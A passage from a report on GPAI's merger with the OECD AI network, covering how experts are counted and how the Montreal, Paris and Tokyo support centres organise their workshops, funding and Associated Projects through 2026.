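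The nomination rules probably followed the concept note rather than ONE AI's terms, which let each OECD country nominate up to two members per group but let partner countries nominate only by invitation. Those terms would have put India and Brazil at a disadvantage in a partnership of equals. The OECD now requires any country that wants to join GPAI to show that it can nominate qualified experts, which would make little sense if countries outside the OECD still needed an invitation.

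It is less certain whether the groups' co-chairs kept the Steering Group seats that the concept note gave them. The OECD's current description of the Steering Group includes governments, business, civil society and the centres, but not the co-chairs. They may have lost their seats, or the description may be incomplete, since it also leaves out trade unions and the technical community, which the concept note had included. The same page omits the centres from its list of Plenary observers, though all three reported to both Plenaries in 2025.

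### How many experts there are

The OECD says the merged community has "over 500" specialists. That is more than three times the MEG's membership in 2023, so most must have come from elsewhere, presumably from ONE AI. An OECD directory that still used ONE AI's full name had 597 entries, but some were for partners outside the network.

Expert counts can vary a lot depending on who is included. GPAI's innovation group had 33 experts in 2023, or 50 people including external experts, observers and junior investigators. Membership lists also give little indication of how active each person is. In 2024, 166 people from ONE AI took part in an OECD survey of experts on risk thresholds for advanced AI.

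## The Montreal and Paris centres after the merger

When GPAI's old working groups stopped producing reports, the centres in Montreal and Paris lost most of their original role. Both now mainly run applied projects with the Tokyo centre, known as GPAI Associated Projects, which are not part of the partnership's official programme of work.

### The Paris workshop and the three-centre network

The three centres' cooperation took shape at a workshop in Paris on 22 and 23 May 2024, while governments were still negotiating the merger. CEIMIA and the Paris centre ran the workshop and modelled it on the 2023 Montreal workshop. About 120 people from 24 countries took part, including some 30 experts from all four working groups, according to CEIMIA's *Rapport d'activités*, which covers the year to March 2025. They spent 12 hours on subjects such as AI safety, wider access to AI and sustainable agriculture,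 and produced 10 project ideas with plans for carrying them out. CEIMIA also reports 59 government representatives in Paris, the same number it gives for Montreal the year before, so one of the figures may be wrong.

The workshop led to a memorandum of understanding between CEIMIA, Inria and NICT. The Tokyo centre did not formally exist then. NICT's *Establishment of GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center* (2024) dates its creation to 1 July. CEIMIA gives the same date for the start of the integrated partnership.

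The three institutions remain independent of one another and have separate funding, but they work together as the Network of Centres for International Cooperation on AI. In CEIMIA's *Network of Centres for International Cooperation in AI*, their method has four steps:

1. In the innovation workshop, experts and government officials design projects around concrete problems.
2. In the lab, researchers carry out exploratory and experimental work.
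3. In the incubator, the centres and sponsoring governments or organisations test promising tools and put them into wider use.
4. In the academy, the centres turn what they have learned into training and teaching materials.

This explains the "Lab, Incubator, and Academy" in GPAI's concept note. It is unclear whether any project has gone through all four steps. Some of the network's main projects are older than the network, and the two that most clearly came out of a workshop only started in 2026.

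CEIMIA says the partnership brings together more than 240 experts, and the OECD repeats the figure on its page about the centres. Elsewhere the OECD puts the expert community at over 500. The smaller number may leave out people who came from ONE AI, but neither organisation explains the difference.

### How CEIMIA's work changed

CEIMIA writes that since the merger it has focused more on associated work, which continues the subjects of its two old groups. It says the OECD coordinates policy projects that need consensus, while the centres take on more exploratory and practical ones.

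The change was gradual. *In the Spotlight* (Gwenaëlle Le Peuch, 2025) still describes CEIMIA as the support organisation for the responsible AI and data governance groups at the Belgrade summit of December 2024. CEIMIA led the organisation of more than 25 sessions there, and the three centres met separately to plan their own work for 2025.

CEIMIA counts 35 project outputs in the year to March 2025, or 40 percent of the 87 since 2021. Many of the 35 probably came from projects that GPAI had approved before the merger, because its old groups published most of their final reports in November 2024. This count is therefore weak evidence that the merger made the centre more productive.

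Some of this work found users. Weave, a platform that CEIMIA developed with the Centre for AI and Climate, offers open data on electricity use from more than two million British homes, and people in over 40 countries have downloaded data from it. For another project, on how governments can share their data with AI developers, CEIMIA and its partners ran pilots with Jigawa State in Nigeria and with government agencies in Türkiye and Uruguay. CEIMIA says more than 60 organisations have tested or adopted its projects' results since 2021. This figure comes closer to measuring impact than most in the MEG's annual reports, but it would be more useful if CEIMIA separated the organisations that adopted a tool from those that only tried it.

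### CEIMIA's funding

Canada and Quebec paid to set up CEIMIA, but it is not clear how much they have contributed since their first commitments ended. The main federal contribution appears to be a C$8.818 million agreement that began in July 2020 and is listed in Canada Economic Development for Quebec Regions' *Grants and Contributions*. The money went to Montréal International, the city's investment promotion agency, to help establish "a new international non-governmental organization working in the field of artificial intelligence". The entry does not name CEIMIA, but the date, place and purpose fit, and the amount is within Canada's original pledge of up to C$10 million.

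CEIMIA's funding agreement was to end on 31 March 2025, according to an earlier entry from Canada Economic Development for Quebec Regions. An amendment that month moved the end date to 30 September but added no money.

In a May 2024 announcement, *Consolider l'écosystème québécois de l'intelligence artificielle* (CNW), Quebec named CEIMIA among the organisations it supports but gave no amount for the centre. Some public support has probably continued, because CEIMIA was still active in November 2026, more than a year after the federal agreement ended, and the OECD describes all three centres as nationally funded.

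CEIMIA's auditors approved its accounts for 2024–2025, but its activity report contains no figures for income or spending. It does list outside money for projects since the centre began work:

| Source | Amount (C$) | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 3.6 million | Data justice and data trusts |
| United Kingdom | 2.1 million over three years | Data for reaching net-zero emissions |
| Singapore | 1.5 million | Privacy-enhancing technologies |
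| Centres of excellence in four countries | 584,000 | Joint projects |
| Philanthropic donors | 475,000 | Completed and future projects |
| International Development Research Centre (IDRC), Canada | 435,000 | Projects supporting low- and middle-income countries |
| Source not named | 200,000 | Making French-language content easier to find |

These items add up to about C$8.9 million, almost two-thirds of it from Britain. CEIMIA gives a total of C$12.1 million, but that is the value of all the projects it takes part in, and some of that money may never have passed through its accounts.

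The British and Singaporean governments paid for particular projects, and there is no sign that either covered CEIMIA's running costs. The net-zero project and the one with Singapore also began well before the merger. The list is therefore weak evidence of whether CEIMIA can raise money for Associated Projects now. A newer supporter, Google's philanthropic arm Google.org, backed a September 2025 webinar on making AI systems work together across industries, according to *CEIMIA in Action* (Séguin, 2025).

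CEIMIA seems to have seen the risk. Its stated priority for 2025–2026 was "resilience", which it planned to achieve by strengthening the three-centre network and diversifying its income.

### Africa and Quebec

CEIMIA's largest plans outside GPAI's official programme are in Africa. In September 2024 it published a five-year strategy for the continent. It wants to mentor teams that build AI systems, help African Union members write national AI strategies, train local experts and carry out applied research.

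The results so far are uneven, with the mentoring work further along than the responsible AI laboratory at the University of Yaoundé II in Cameroon. In her introduction to the activity report, CEIMIA's director, Sophie Fallaha, lists the laboratory's launch among the year's achievements, but the more detailed account describes a feasibility study and a three-day workshop, planned for April 2025, to discuss the "future" laboratory.

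CEIMIA has also taken on much work in Canada that has little to do with GPAI. It studies how recommendation systems on streaming platforms could make Quebec's French-language culture easier to find. In July 2025, during Canada's G7 presidency, it organised a workshop with the federal government on helping companies apply the G7's principles for advanced AI. In August 2026, IVADO, a Montreal AI research consortium, announced that four major Quebec parties had endorsed a code of conduct it had written with CEIMIA for using AI in politics (IVADO, 2026). That November, IVADO, CEIMIA and Future Earth Canada proposed 48 good practices for buying AI responsibly.

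Fallaha said in May 2026 that CEIMIA intended to align its future work with Canada's forthcoming national AI strategy. CEIMIA probably needs federal money, so the plan makes sense, but it could also move the centre's work further towards Canadian priorities.

### The Paris centre

Because the Paris centre is part of Inria, it is probably less exposed than CEIMIA when a single grant ends.

Aurélie Simard directs the centre and represents it in the network. After hosting the 2024 workshop, Inria organised further workshops with CEIMIA and NICT around the Paris AI summit of February 2025. These workshops drew more than 150 people and covered topics including data sharing and AI's effects on the environment.

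It is harder to tell which current projects Paris leads. The OECD's *About the Centres of the GPAI Expert Community* credits only one activity to Inria alone, the AI Grand Challenge, which is part of a programme for students. But Inria probably has a leading part in the network's project on AI and work, because that project continues the subject of one of the groups Paris used to support, and the OECD still lists the Paris centre as the contact for that group's archive.

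### Two programmes that outlasted the working groups

Scaling Responsible AI Solutions is the easiest project to follow through the merger. GPAI launched it in 2023 to help teams developing AI systems expand their use without neglecting the risks. Mentors help each team deal with problems such as biased results or poor protection of personal data as its system grows.

For the second round, in 2024, the organisers wanted more teams and mentors from developing countries. CEIMIA extended the project to West Africa with IDRC, a Canadian public body that funds research in developing countries. Between April and June, 40 African mentors had ten hours of training on GPAI's tools, AI governance in Africa, AI assessment, and gender equality. About 20 of them now run the African programme with IDRC and the African Centre for Technology Studies. CEIMIA provides technical support under a formal agreement.

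In 2025 the centres invited applications for a third global cohort, this time as an Associated Project, and the work was to continue in 2026. The merger seems to have changed the project's official status more than its method. The project already had partners and funding beyond GPAI's working groups, which must have made the move easier. CEIMIA reports that African teams learned about data governance and reducing bias, but it offers little evidence that their systems became safer or reached more people as a result.

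The student programme changed more. It began in 2021 under the future of work group, which Paris supported, and now involves all three centres. CEIMIA runs SimuvAction, Inria runs the AI Grand Challenge, and NICT supports student-led field research. Students from the three programmes meet online and at GPAI events to compare their research, and together they produce reports, videos, technical tools and policy briefs. Two more institutions joined the programme after its original group stopped publishing. This would have been harder to arrange when each centre supported its own groups.

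### The projects planned for 2026

The OECD says the centres are supporting nine Associated Projects in 2026, but describes only seven:

| Project | Purpose | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling Responsible AI Solutions | Mentor teams that are developing AI systems | GPAI project from 2023 |
| Government Data Sharing Roadmap | Help public bodies share data for AI, including through workshops for GPAI members | Earlier work on governments as providers of data |
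| VIADUCT | Find lawful and attractive ways for data holders to share data with AI developers | Not stated |
| AI@Work Labs Network | Connect laboratories that study AI's effects on work | Not stated, but close to the future of work group's subject |
| Student communities | Involve students in research and debate on AI | Future of work group, 2021 |
| Multilingual and multicultural AI | Develop datasets and models that reflect more languages and cultures | Tokyo workshop, 2025 |
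| Living labs for impact | Collect, test and share good practices on an open online platform | Tokyo workshop, 2025 |

At least three of the seven continue work that started before the merger. The last two are examples of how the workshop is supposed to generate new projects.

The Tokyo workshop took place on 28 and 29 May 2025. More than 170 people from 41 countries took part, 137 of them in person, according to the ITU Association of Japan's *GPAI Tokyo Innovation Workshop 2025* (2025). Government officials made up the largest share, at 44 percent. Participants split into 12 groups to work on AI in developing countries, open-source AI, languages and cultures, and compatibility between countries' AI rules.

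One proposal was for a consortium to build datasets for neglected languages and ways to test whether AI systems are culturally safe. Another was for "living labs" where people could share examples of AI use and learn from them. The centres included both in their 2026 plan. Two other proposals, for a detailed map of where AI governance frameworks overlap or conflict and for a review of tools for governing open-source AI, do not appear among the seven projects, though they could be among the two projects that the OECD does not describe.

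The centres reported the workshop's results to the Plenary in June 2025. The OECD's *Advancing human-centric AI* lists more work on an AI policy toolkit for developing countries as part of the planned follow-up. The toolkit later became one of GPAI's main official projects.

The 2026 workshop, the first in Latin America, was held in Rio de Janeiro on 19 and 20 May. CEIMIA led the organising at the invitation of Brazil's science ministry. CEIMIA's *Innovation Workshop Associated with the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026) lists 75 participants from more than fifteen countries, less than half the attendance in Tokyo. *Rio de Janeiro Hosted the GPAI Innovation Workshop 2026* (2026), from the local organiser, IIA-LNCC, gives about 60 international experts and 27 Brazilian ones, which together exceed CEIMIA's total unless the two groups overlap. The subjects included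 public understanding of AI, international cooperation, the use of local knowledge and, again, cultural diversity.

Brazil's internet steering committee, CGI.br (2026), approved 80,000 reais in sponsorship for the workshop, and two private organisations also sponsored it. Sponsorship is a practical way around the lack of a shared budget, but it means the workshop needs a new host willing to find money each time.

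### Freedom and distance from GPAI's core work

The Rio organisers argue most openly for the new arrangement. In IIA-LNCC's *About the Workshop*, they say that OECD discussions often involved more political bureaucracy, so GPAI's coordinators kept independent initiatives to preserve its "agility, diversity of perspectives, and intellectual freedom". The organisers were not well placed to judge the OECD side, since they also wrongly describe the three centres as the coordinators of GPAI as a whole. But they have a point about procedure, because an Associated Project does not need the Plenary's approval and the centres can therefore try an idea before 46 governments agree on it.

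*The Network of Centres of the GPAI Expert Community’s Innovation Workshop*, from the OECD, makes a milder version of the same argument. The centres' experiments are meant to complement consensus-based policy work, since governments have something concrete to discuss if a tool works in a pilot. Member governments can propose projects, supply examples or test the results.

GPAI's experts already had much of this freedom before the merger. They ran practical projects and controlled their own reports, and did both under GPAI's own name. The innovation workshop began as a way to match GPAI's experts with governments' needs, but is now mainly a source of ideas for Associated Projects. On balance, the centres look more like partners of GPAI than part of its core, and CEIMIA's growing domestic work supports this view.

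The centres' work is not completely separate from the official programme. According to NICT's *Report on the Tokyo Centre’s Participation in the GPAI Plenary Meeting* (2026), all three directors presented their joint projects at the June 2026 Plenary in Paris under an agenda item reserved for associated work. Harayama also spoke under the item on agentic AI, an official project, and reported on the Tokyo centre's interviews with companies and other organisations in several countries. A centre can thus still do practical research for the official programme when it works with the OECD Secretariat. In NICT's account, only Tokyo had such a role, while Montreal and Paris reported only on associated projects.
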